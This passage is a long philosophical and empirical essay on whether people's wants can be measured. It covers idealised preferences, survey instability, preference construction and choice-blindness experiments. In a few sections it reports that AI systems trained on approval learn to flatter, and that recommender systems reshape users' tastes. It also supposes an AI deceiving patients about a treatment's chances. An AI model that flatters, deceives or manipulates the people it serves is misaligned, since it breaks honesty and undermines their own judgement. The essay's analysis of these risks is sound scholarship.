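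Other writers have questioned whether ideal preferences are the right target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats them as one possible goal alongside instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel argues for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. This requires less agreement, because two people can accept a fair way of choosing between a bypass and a lunch club while still wanting different things. But endorsement "on reflection" is still partly idealised, since people who would endorse a principle after thinking about it may not endorse it now.

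### Aspirations and passing approval

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their reactions during a conversation. People say they want an assistant that is accurate and honest, but when they compare replies they tend to reward the one that agrees with them, so a system trained on their approval learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train for competence, subject to limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let a system adapt to different cultures and values only within those limits.

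The proposal gives people's general statements more weight than their particular choices, whereas in Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries the choices were the better guide. Both can be right, because Ellis and Huang were predicting people's next choice, and someone who likes flattery may well choose the flattering reply.

Kazeev and Phan recommend research on systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, which is close to Brandt's idea. They are less enthusiastic about asking people directly what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They accept that such questions improve on ordinary feedback, but say that the person's existing opinions can still distort the answer.

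Kazeev and Phan differ from Yudkowsky mainly in that they won't let even an idealised want override the limits. If fully informed people would endorse a kind deception, such as exaggerating a treatment's chances of success so that patients keep taking it, an AI following extrapolated wishes would deceive the patients, while one built to Kazeev and Phan's design would not. They defend the limits as preconditions for achieving almost any goal, so their case does not rest entirely on what people aspire to.

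Some of their evidence that people's wants conflict with their aspirations is weak. They cite a 2023 survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Someone who detests bribery could still agree, because the statement is about how the world works. Agreeing with it doesn't show a want for bribery that an AI would need to resist.

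### Simulating an informed public

Yudkowsky thought that a system might predict the informed wishes of a whole population more reliably than those of any one person. The political scientist Scott Althaus had already tried something similar on a small scale. In "Information Effects in Collective Preferences" (1998), he used policy questions from the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992 to estimate what the public would have said if everyone had been well informed. The method has five steps:

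1. Score each respondent's political knowledge from factual questions in the survey.
2. Fit an equation that predicts answers to a policy question from the knowledge score, from characteristics such as income, education and sex, and from the score multiplied by each characteristic.
3. Give everyone the top knowledge score and leave their other characteristics as they are.
4. Use the equation to calculate how likely each person would then be to give each answer.
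5. Average these probabilities and compare the result with what people actually said.

The multiplied terms let knowledge affect different groups differently. Suppose a council surveys residents about a bypass, gives them a ten-question quiz about it, and obtains this equation:

support = 0.60 − 0.03*K* − 0.10*D* + 0.05*KD*

*K* is the number of correct answers, and *D* is 1 for drivers and 0 for everyone else. Each correct answer goes with 2 points more support among drivers (−0.03 + 0.05) and 3 points less among non-drivers. Half the town drives. Drivers average 6 correct answers and non-drivers 3, so 62% of drivers and 51% of non-drivers support the bypass, or 56.5% of the town. With *K* set to 10 for everyone, support rises to 70% among drivers and falls to 30% among non-drivers, and the total drops to exactly 50%. (Real studies use curves that keep every prediction between 0 and 100%.)

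Althaus found that opinion typically shifted by several percentage points, which on some questions changed which side had a majority. The actual public looked more progressive than the simulated one on some issues and more conservative on others. Larry Bartels had earlier used a similar method on American presidential elections. He estimated that individual voters' chances of choosing a candidate differed by about 10 points on average from what they would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out in the totals, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with an informed electorate.

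These figures estimate what well-informed people with the same recorded characteristics say. They show how the actual respondents would answer with more knowledge only if knowledge causes the difference in answers. Some non-drivers may have studied the bypass because they already hated it, in which case teaching the others the same facts might not turn them against it. Knowledgeable people may also differ from their neighbours in ways the survey doesn't record, such as how much they trust the government. In groups where hardly anyone gets top marks, the equation extrapolates beyond most of the data. It also assumes that nothing else would change if everyone became well informed, though politicians would presumably campaign differently.

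A perfect score on a politics quiz also falls far short of Brandt's vivid attention to every relevant fact. In work published in 2001, Martin Gilens found that specific facts mattered even to people with plenty of general political knowledge. In an experiment, he told some respondents that the crime rate had been falling, which made them less keen on spending more on prisons. Because he chose at random whom to tell, his result is better evidence that information changes wants than a comparison between people who already know different amounts. Real deliberation among citizens goes further by giving people both information and time to argue about it.

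### Whose informed judgement?

Even a perfect experiment needs an account of what it means to be fully informed, and in the mid-1990s two philosophers doubted that anyone could give one. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between whole lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and a life in business. Choosing either life would change what the chooser loves and hates, so to compare them she would have to weigh the satisfactions of two different people she might become.

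In a 1995 review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and distinguishes two objections to relying on it. The first is that it may lack authority. Connie Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and people may not care what their informed selves would want. A pacifist, for example, might reasonably refuse her informed self's advice if becoming informed would harden her to violence. The second objection is that there may be no single standpoint from which someone could appreciate all the lives open to her.

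Gerald Beaulieu (1997) replied to the point about authority. Rosati held that these theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts a person's ideals among her motives, so the pacifist's ideal of gentleness would help determine what her informed self wants for her. This works as long as the ideal survives the process of becoming informed, but the objection was about a process that might destroy it.

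David Sobel argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that a description of a life may not convey what it is like to live it, so the informed self would have to experience each life from the inside. If she experiences them one after another, she can't live the later ones as somebody who knows nothing else, and that ignorance may be an important part of, say, growing up Amish. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she still has to compare the lives, and she may not judge them all fairly by the tastes she has at that moment. Sobel also suggested that the informed self might see her ordinary self as people see a future self with severe brain damage, and think her better off dead.

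Railton's defenders can answer that the adviser must care about the actual person's good. That rules out a contemptuous adviser, but it adds a condition that information alone doesn't satisfy. They can instead ask for less than full information. Loeb's thirsty man needs only one fact about a glass, and the taxi passenger needs only a bus timetable. This second reply seems to me the best one for most of what a council wants to know. It doesn't help with Rosati's choices between lives, where the relevant information includes what it is like to have become a different person.

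### The island and the flat

Suppose Ruth is retiring and could move to a cottage on a remote island or a flat in the middle of town. She will spend a month in each before she decides.

Let *q* be her taste for quiet, between 0 and 1. She values the island at 10*q* and the flat at 10(1 − *q*), and she starts with *q* at 0.5, so she has no preference. If she goes to the island first, she grows used to the silence, and *q* rises to 0.7. Her month in the flat then lowers it by only 0.1, because she now goes out less and sees less of the town. She ends with *q* at 0.6, so she values the island at 6 and the flat at 4, and wants the island. If she goes to the flat first, *q* falls to 0.3 and her month on the island raises it only to 0.4, so she wants the flat, even though she has again spent a month in each place.

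More visits may not help. If each further month has half the effect of the one before, *q* settles near 0.63 when she starts on the island and near 0.37 when she starts in the flat, however often she returns. Sobel's forgetful adviser would not solve the problem either. Starting afresh each time, she would rate the island at 7 after her month there and the flat at 7 after her month in town. When both memories came back, she would need some taste for quiet to compare them, and she could not learn from either month which taste to use.

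A defender of idealised wants could choose the order that leads to the more reasonable want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses James Griffin's claim that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable, valuable or good. But anyone applying that standard to Ruth would have to know which home was better for her before finding out which she would want.

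A more modest answer is to count only the wants that emerge in every acceptable order. On this rule, Ruth has an idealised want for somewhere warm and dry, which she forms in either order, but none for the island over the flat. The rule would also stop a town council from deciding what residents would want by choosing what to show them first. Yudkowsky's suggestion for extrapolated wishes is less strict. If the first order of evaluation produced no agreement, the AI could try a second, and should give up if that failed too. Agreement under one order would be enough, so which order is tried first could still determine the result.

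As I have described Ruth, she didn't want the island before she went. She was disposed to start wanting it if she saw it first, and equally disposed to start wanting the flat if she saw that first. If one of these dispositions counts as a want she already had, so does the other. She might have had two conflicting wants, but nothing in her earlier thoughts, feelings or conduct suggests that she had either.

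Fred is different, since he wanted the diamond all along and learning where it was only changed which box he wanted. The taxi passenger had likewise wanted a cheap way to the hospital for years. In both cases the new want, for box B or for the minibus, serves a goal the person already had, and the order in which they learned the facts would make no difference.

Ruth would be more like them if she had always slept with the windows shut against the traffic and spent her holidays on empty beaches. She might then have wanted quiet without realizing it, and a month on the island would bring out that want, while a month in town would mask it. Her final choice could be the same whether or not she already had this want, so a researcher would have to look at how she lived before she saw either home.

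## The view that the question creates the want

Many psychologists and political scientists think that, on much of what surveys ask, most people are like Ruth before her visits. They don't yet have a want, only a disposition to form one. When the resident who has never thought about bypasses ticks "yes", she has no earlier want for a bypass that her answer could report or misreport. If this is typical, people who complain that questionnaires miss hidden wants are often wrong to assume that those wants existed.

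### Answers that change between interviews

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that had put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. Converse also found that people's first and second answers predicted their third equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have been the better predictor.

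Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than one in five people had a real opinion on it. Political scientists call the other answers "non-attitudes". Converse still thought most people had opinions about some issues. One man might care about civil rights and ignore foreign aid, while his neighbour did the reverse. People also gave much steadier answers about subjects they had brought up unprompted.

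A quite different public could produce the same pattern. Suppose a council repeatedly asks two towns whether they want a bypass. In the divided town, 36% of residents have a fixed answer, split evenly between yes and no, and the other 64% toss a coin each time. In the leaning town, half the residents say yes 80% of the time, and the other half say no 80% of the time.

| Residents who give the same answer in | Divided town | Leaning town |
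|---|---|---|
| 2 interviews | 68% | 68% |
| 3 interviews | 52% | 52% |
| 4 interviews | 44% | 41% |
| 10 interviews | 36% | 11% |

Converse had three interviews, which aren't enough to tell these towns apart. (His real questions were less evenly balanced, which probably gave his test more power than it has in this example.) The difference matters because most people in the divided town have no view about the bypass, while everyone in the leaning town is inclined one way or the other.

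### Whatever comes to mind

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) explains how people could lean toward one side of an issue without having a settled opinion. It suggests that most people have reasons, called considerations, on both sides of most issues. Someone answering a survey question averages the considerations that happen to come to mind, which are more likely to be ones she has thought about recently.

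Suppose a resident has ten considerations about the bypass. Eight favour it, such as the noise of lorries, and two count against it, such as the loss of a meadow. If one comes to mind at random and she answers from it, she says yes 80% of the time. If three come to mind independently and she goes with the majority, she says yes about 90% of the time, and her chance of giving the same answer in two interviews rises from 68% to 81%. This would explain why people who know more about politics, and have more considerations ready, tend to give steadier answers.

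Zaller and Feldman tested the model using interviews from 1987, with 457 people in May and 360 in June. Interviewers asked about policies such as government services and recorded what went through people's minds. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more spending on services because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose remarks over both months all favoured one side gave the same answer both times in 87% to 96% of cases, depending on the issue. Those whose remarks were evenly balanced did so in 50% to 59% of cases, though these groups contained only 7 to 11 people each.

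One of the model's predictions failed. People should answer more steadily if they first stop to think about what the question means, because more considerations will come to mind. But stopping to think made no clear difference among well-informed people, and less-informed people who did so answered less steadily. The comparison was flawed, because only the version that didn't ask people to stop and think explicitly let them say they had no interest in the issue. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which giving reasons made people's reported attitudes worse predictors. Perhaps people asked for reasons think of what is easy to put into words and neglect what they feel.

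Zaller and Feldman conclude that most people have no "true attitude" as specific as a typical survey question. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that they had no wants before the question. The teacher very likely wanted good schools and a smaller government in both months, but lacked a settled view about how much of one to give up for the other. The question prompted the teacher to form that view, or at least an answer, from wants that were already there. Zaller later allowed for attitudes that are harder to shape, which his earlier model had overlooked.

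### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence that people construct their preferences comes from gambling. *The Construction of Preference* describes a study that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran at a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

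Participants chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. For that 87%, the bet they seemed to prefer depended on whether they were asked to choose or to name a price. Economists tried hard to get rid of these "preference reversals". David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the studies, including that psychologists had run them, and still found reversals after controlling for these flaws.

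The main cause seems to be that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. When the prizes were things like dinners or cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Similar discrepancies affect public policy. In one problem, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a number to make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

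So people may have no fixed rate for trading public money against lives until somebody asks for one, and different ways of asking produce different rates. Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third umpire is closest to being right about preferences, at least when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

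However, people can want two things without having a preference between them. Everybody at the casino presumably wanted to win chips and avoid losing them. Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated their choices, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Their success could mean either that practice revealed what people had wanted all along or that it taught them to construct consistent preferences.

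### Opinions about laws that don't exist

We can be surer that people had no earlier want when the thing they are asked about doesn't exist. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, though there was no such act. The share fell sharply when interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the matter. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reports that when the polling company YouGov tried the same question in Britain, 18% gave an opinion, 9% for repeal and 9% against. Men were twice as likely as women to offer one.

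*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that people who give opinions on made-up policy issues are not answering at random. When members of the British public were asked to evaluate such issues, a significant minority did so. Those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, especially if they had been asked about their interest beforehand, and those who knew more about politics were less likely to. Sturgis and Smith conclude that people try to work out what the question probably means, then answer based on their party loyalties and current political debate. Someone who supports repealing the Public Affairs Act may be expressing a long-standing want for less regulation.

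He still had no earlier want to repeal that act, and the question didn't necessarily give him one. He would probably do nothing to get it repealed, feel no disappointment if Parliament kept it, and drop the subject on learning that the act didn't exist. On a dispositional account, ticking a box isn't enough to count as a want. These studies show that questions can create answers, but not that they create wants.

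They also give some idea of how often people claim wants they don't have, which is *f* in the misreporting formula. If 9% of people will support repealing a law that doesn't exist, a council should be cautious when 9% support a scheme that few of them have heard of. But an *f* measured on fictitious laws may be far too high for lunch clubs, because everyone is familiar with lunch.

### Prices from random digits

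A gambler may want to win without knowing what a bet is worth to him. In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec studied how such values arise. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. They had reason to answer honestly, because some of them would really buy a product.

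Their digits had nothing to do with keyboards, yet students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Nearly everyone would still pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because people knew which product they valued more, but a random number helped determine how much they would pay for either.

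Later studies found smaller effects. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found anchoring in 2010, but it was weaker among people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, on how much people must be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof failed to anchor the prices at which people would sell a bottle of wine.

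So the original $40 gap is a poor guide to how far an irrelevant number usually moves people. The replications don't show that people have a precise inner price, because someone can resist random digits and still give answers that change with the question, as the casino gamblers did. Even the original result suggests that some wants existed beforehand, since nearly all the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, which would be odd if they had constructed everything on the spot.

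### The reply from measurement error

People with stable wants can also give unstable answers if the question is bad. Suppose a council asks residents in the spring, and again in the autumn, to rate their support for "better transport" out of 10. One resident thinks of buses the first time and roads the second, so her rating changes although her wants don't. Christopher Achen made the general point in 1975, using the kind of data that Converse had analysed.

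Statisticians call the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people the reliability of a question. The rest is noise. If the noise in one interview is independent of the noise in the next, then

observed correlation = true stability × √(reliability in wave 1 × reliability in wave 2).

Suppose the correlation between answers in two waves of a survey is 0.4, which makes the public look fickle. If the question has a reliability of 0.5 in both waves, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is also 0.5, and the true stability is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. People's underlying positions have changed much less than their answers.

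With only two waves, the researcher has to take the reliability of 0.5 from another source. With three, she can estimate it, provided that the reliability stays the same and earlier positions affect later ones only through the position in between. Suppose neighbouring waves have a correlation of 0.4 and the first and third have a correlation of 0.32. The reliability is then 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.32 = 0.5. If all three correlations were 0.4, matching Converse's pattern, the reliability would be 0.4 and the true stability 1. Converse took this pattern as evidence that most people had no opinion, but under these assumptions it would be evidence that nobody's opinion had changed.

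Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported this reply in 2008 by averaging people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject. If errors are independent, they tend to cancel in the average. In the example, the average of four questions would have a reliability of 0.8, and its correlation between waves would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, rising to about 0.73 with ten questions. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that such averages were much more stable than single answers and nearly as stable as people's party loyalties.

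This is strong evidence against the idea that most people answer at random about everything. It is weaker evidence against Zaller and Feldman, whose model also predicts that a person's answers will have a steady average, as in the leaning town. They object that when "error" makes up half or more of the variation in answers, calling it error doesn't explain it. The two sides disagree partly about words. If a resident's steady lean towards the bypass also shows in what she does and feels, a dispositionalist can call it a want, or at least part of one. But an average over many questions about transport may reveal only a general want for quieter streets, which someone can have for years without ever wanting this bypass.

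High reliability doesn't mean that answers are true, either. If the widower says every year that he doesn't want company, his answer is perfectly reliable, and correcting for noise won't change it, even if it's false.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists accept that people's choices depend on irrelevant details but still hope to find their true preferences. They propose to work out what somebody would choose without inattention, poor reasoning or weak will, and to base policy on that. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification" in 2016. They argued that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has given a good psychological reason to think such an agent exists.

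They consider a man in a cafeteria who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control, he might want whichever he saw first. He would not be mistaken about what either contained or how it would affect him. An economist who hopes to find his true preference by correcting his errors may therefore find that the man has no such preference.

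Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. They are trying to find out what would make people better off, and a preference free of obvious mistakes may be good evidence of that even if nothing in the person's head corresponds to it. This is a fair defence of using purified preferences to guide policy, but it is less help to someone looking for a collective will, because it means giving up the claim that purified preferences are what people already want.

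The criticism is limited too, because it counts only against the idea that a complete and consistent ranking of everything lies behind people's muddled choices. The widower can want company without having such a ranking, just as the man in the cafeteria can be hungry without preferring cake to fruit.

### Systems that shape the wants they serve

If asking a question can help form a want, a machine that people talk to every day may form many. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers of AI systems should stop treating people's preferences as a fixed target. A recommender system that promotes short, exciting videos may make its users less willing to watch long ones, and then satisfy the taste it has created. The system is doing well by the usual standard, because its users are getting what they want.

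They propose to model preferences as changing. At each step, the state of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs depend on their previous values, on what the system does, and on how it presents options and asks questions. They thus treat elicitation as an intervention, much as Slovic does. They divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and values.

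Since a system could succeed by changing people, Kanwal and Tran add constraints. The system should not set a person's passing wants against her values, and she should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it. The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It should also limit how far it moves her preferences from what they would otherwise have become.

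To apply that limit, designers compare her expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose a reader's taste for long articles would have stayed at 0.60, but over three months with the system it falls to 0.57, 0.50 and 0.45. The gaps are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to 0.28. If the total budget is 0.30 and the maximum gap is 0.12, the system stays within the budget but exceeds the maximum in the third month. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to control the speed of change, but their definition caps the size of the gap at any moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of 0.11.

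The limit is important because a person's approval of a change in retrospect isn't enough to justify it. A system that changed her thoroughly enough could make her glad of it. But choosing the baseline requires a judgement about which influences are legitimate. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination, and suggest that a human tutor might serve as the baseline for a teaching system.

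Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch with no experiment of its own, and some of the evidence they cite doesn't directly concern wants. One Facebook experiment changed which posts 689,003 people saw and found a shift in the emotions they expressed, which isn't necessarily a shift in what they wanted. The proposed system is also supposed to improve the person's "true experienced well-being", which it has to estimate because nobody can observe it directly. So even if interaction forms many preferences, designers who follow Kanwal and Tran still need a standard that interaction didn't create.

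### How to tell an unnoticed want from a readiness to form one

Someone with an unnoticed want and someone with only a disposition to form it may give the same answer to a question and say the same thing after a trial lunch. Their explanations afterwards won't show which of the two they had, because experiments on "choice blindness" have found that people sometimes defend choices they never made. As with Ruth, a researcher has to look for effects of the want that appeared before anything could have created it.

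The widower brightens when a neighbour calls, but the visit might create a want each time. Better evidence that he already wants company would be that he takes the long way home past a busy café, goes to the window when he hears the gate, and is restless on days when nobody comes. A man who was merely ready to want company would do none of this until company was on offer. Wanting company also has to explain the behaviour better than the alternatives do. If he takes the long way home in the rain when the café is shut, he may just like walking.

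The council could also run an experiment by recording such signs for a month before mentioning a lunch club, then introducing the club to a random half of residents with a talk about the food and to the other half with a talk about the cost. If people already wanted company, those who had shown the signs should tend to enjoy the lunches and keep coming, whichever talk they heard. If the talk created the want, the two halves should differ, and the earlier signs should predict little. Both could happen at once, since a talk can strengthen an existing want.

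The experiment could miss a want that had been completely inactive all month. But if a supposed want never affects what someone does, thinks or feels until he is asked about it, and how he is asked determines which want appears, there is little reason to say he had it before.

### What there was to miss

People who argue that questionnaires can't reveal what a people wants sometimes point to how easily answers change. If questions often create answers, changeable answers are poor evidence for unnoticed wants, because people with no earlier wants would change their answers just as easily. Those making the argument then need separate evidence for each want, such as the widower's conduct.

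The view also loses the idea of an omission for wants that questions create. If nobody wanted a bypass before being asked, a form that leaves out the question doesn't miss a want. A survey that includes it may still mislead the council. Suppose 30% of a town want the bypass, 10% want to stop it, and 60% have no want either way and toss a coin. The survey reports 60% for and 40% against. If the council asks again a year later, it will get about the same totals, although 30% of the town will have switched sides. Half of the people who said yes had no want for the bypass, yet the steady result looks like the town's settled will.

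The argument still holds for the broader wants from which people construct their answers. A form with questions only about the bypass could easily fail to record the resident's older want for a quiet street.

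## How well people can report their own dispositions

A resident who has wanted a quiet street for years can tell a pollster so only if she knows she wants one. How often people know such things is a factual question that psychologists have argued about since the 1970s. Some of them have been arguing about different things, because people can be ignorant of their wants in different ways.

People may not know what they want. A widower might want company and sincerely deny it. They may know what they want but not how strongly. A house-hunter might tell an agent that a garden matters most to her, then give up the garden to save ten minutes on the train. Or they may not know why they want something. A man may think he likes a coat for its cut when he really likes it because his father had one.

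People's mistakes about their own reasons do the least damage to a survey. If 60% of a town want a lunch club and say so, the total is right even if everyone is wrong about why they want it. Reasons matter more when the council decides what to provide. The resident who asked for police, for example, would have been satisfied with street lamps.

### Identical stockings

The best-known evidence against self-report is about people's reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position might have affected them, almost everyone denied it.

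People's reports were judged against the pattern of choices across all 52 people. Because the stockings were identical, something like position had to explain why the choices favored one side. But the pattern can't show which individuals position influenced. Someone choosing at random would have picked the right-hand pair a quarter of the time, so some of the people who denied that position influenced them were probably right.

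Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it. They are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither, as when a stocking's position affects whether people choose it.

None of this suggests that the shoppers didn't know what they wanted. They presumably wanted good stockings, and the interviewer had asked about quality, not wants. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite this study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to detect. For example, a shopper might correctly notice that the last pair felt softest without being able to notice that this was because it was last.

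*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate replies from AI systems, makes a similar distinction. A rater who says she chose a reply because it was helpful may be describing her impression accurately, even if she can't identify the features that made it seem helpful. A developer can learn from her report that she wants helpful replies, but not whether this one seemed helpful only because it was long.

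### Shocks, snakes and forgotten opinions

Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments on how strongly people feel. In one, published by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in 1969, people took painful electric shocks while learning a task, and the experimenter then asked them to do it again. He told some that the research was very important, and others only that he was curious about what would happen. Those given the weaker reason learned better the second time, and their skin responded less to the shocks, as if they hurt less, but they didn't report significantly less pain.

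In a 1967 experiment, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray played sounds to people who feared snakes and told them they were hearing their own hearts. The beat sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when a slide showed a snake. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were meaningless, but they didn't say they were any less frightened of snakes.

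In most of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson found, the treatment changed people's behaviour or bodily responses without significantly changing their reports. Only two of the studies published a correlation between reports and behaviour, and in both it was about zero. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other researchers, and three still had data, which also gave correlations close to zero. Nisbett and Wilson took the missing figures as a sign that those correlations weren't positive either, but the lack of published figures is weak evidence for that.

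These experiments also assume that behaviour measures feeling better than self-report does. But a man may walk up to a snake because he has decided to be brave, while feeling as much fear as ever. His report of fear would then be right, even though the distance he walked would make him seem less afraid.

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) had a firmer standard because they had recorded people's opinions a week before their experiment. They got these people to write essays against their own views while feeling free to refuse, and the writers' opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week before, the writers gave their new opinions. People who hadn't changed their minds remembered accurately. So someone can know what she thinks now and be wrong about how long she has thought it. A council therefore can't rely on asking residents whether they wanted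 a bypass before its letter arrived.

### Defending answers they never gave

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had begun one themselves. In a 2005 experiment, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. In three of the trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

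People failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time and had still not detected 70% of them by the end, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study that extended the method to younger people. Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted the face they had picked, not the one in their hand. Their original preference was apparently still shaping their explanations, even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

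The same laboratory then tried the trick on opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a paper survey of moral statements on a clipboard. When a participant turned the pages, two of the statements came away and exposed versions with the opposite meaning, but her ratings stayed the same. For example, if she had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail, she now seemed to have agreed that it should be forbidden to. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

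During a Swedish general election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants detected at most 22% of the changes, and 92% of them accepted a summary score that put them in the opposite camp. The researchers counted at least 48% as open to switching coalitions, while ordinary polls had put the figure at no more than 10%.

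That effect on voting intentions did not appear in a larger experiment that other researchers ran in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Participants were less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't detected the change. An attitude that people can't bring to mind might well show up this way, as lower confidence in the opposite view.

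All these experiments check a person's answer against what the same person said or chose a few minutes earlier, so they test whether people stick to their answers and can't show whether the first answer was true. A participant may have had no settled view, like many people in Converse's surveys, or she may have had one but trusted the record in front of her, since people don't expect their own questionnaires to change. *Depolarizing American voters*, which gave Americans false feedback about their own survey responses, supports the second kind of explanation. It suggests that participants treat their answers as behaviour and infer what must have led to them.

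The swap in a choice blindness experiment may also create a preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that people start to like the substituted option more within seconds. Choice blindness is therefore strong evidence that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, but weaker evidence that they lacked a want, and no evidence that they had wants they would deny.

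### Partners on paper and in person

Opinions about e-mail monitoring may be shallow, but most people have thought about what they want in a partner. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel compared what 163 students said they wanted with whom they liked at speed-dating events. The students first rated how much they cared about looks, earning prospects and a pleasant personality. They then met about a dozen people for four minutes each and rated them. If the students knew their own preferences, those who said looks mattered most should have responded to looks most strongly.

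The students' stated preferences did not predict which traits attracted them, either at the event or over the following month. The men had said they cared more about looks than the women did, and the women had said they cared more about earnings, but neither difference appeared in their attraction to the people they met. This is evidence that the students did not know well how strongly they wanted these traits, since nothing suggested that anyone secretly wanted an unpleasant partner.

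Speed-dating may be an unfair test of whether stated preferences predict choices, because the people who attend may all be reasonably attractive and successful. A woman who won't date anyone without a job can't show that preference in a room full of students. Li explained in ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things* that men and women differ mainly in what they want to avoid, and that the low end of the range may be missing from such events. *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices*, by Li, Yong and colleagues, presents evidence that stated preferences do show in early choices.

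In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test with 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner and how well each trait described their current partner or, if they were single, the person they most wanted as a partner. They also answered six questions about how romantically interested they were in that person.

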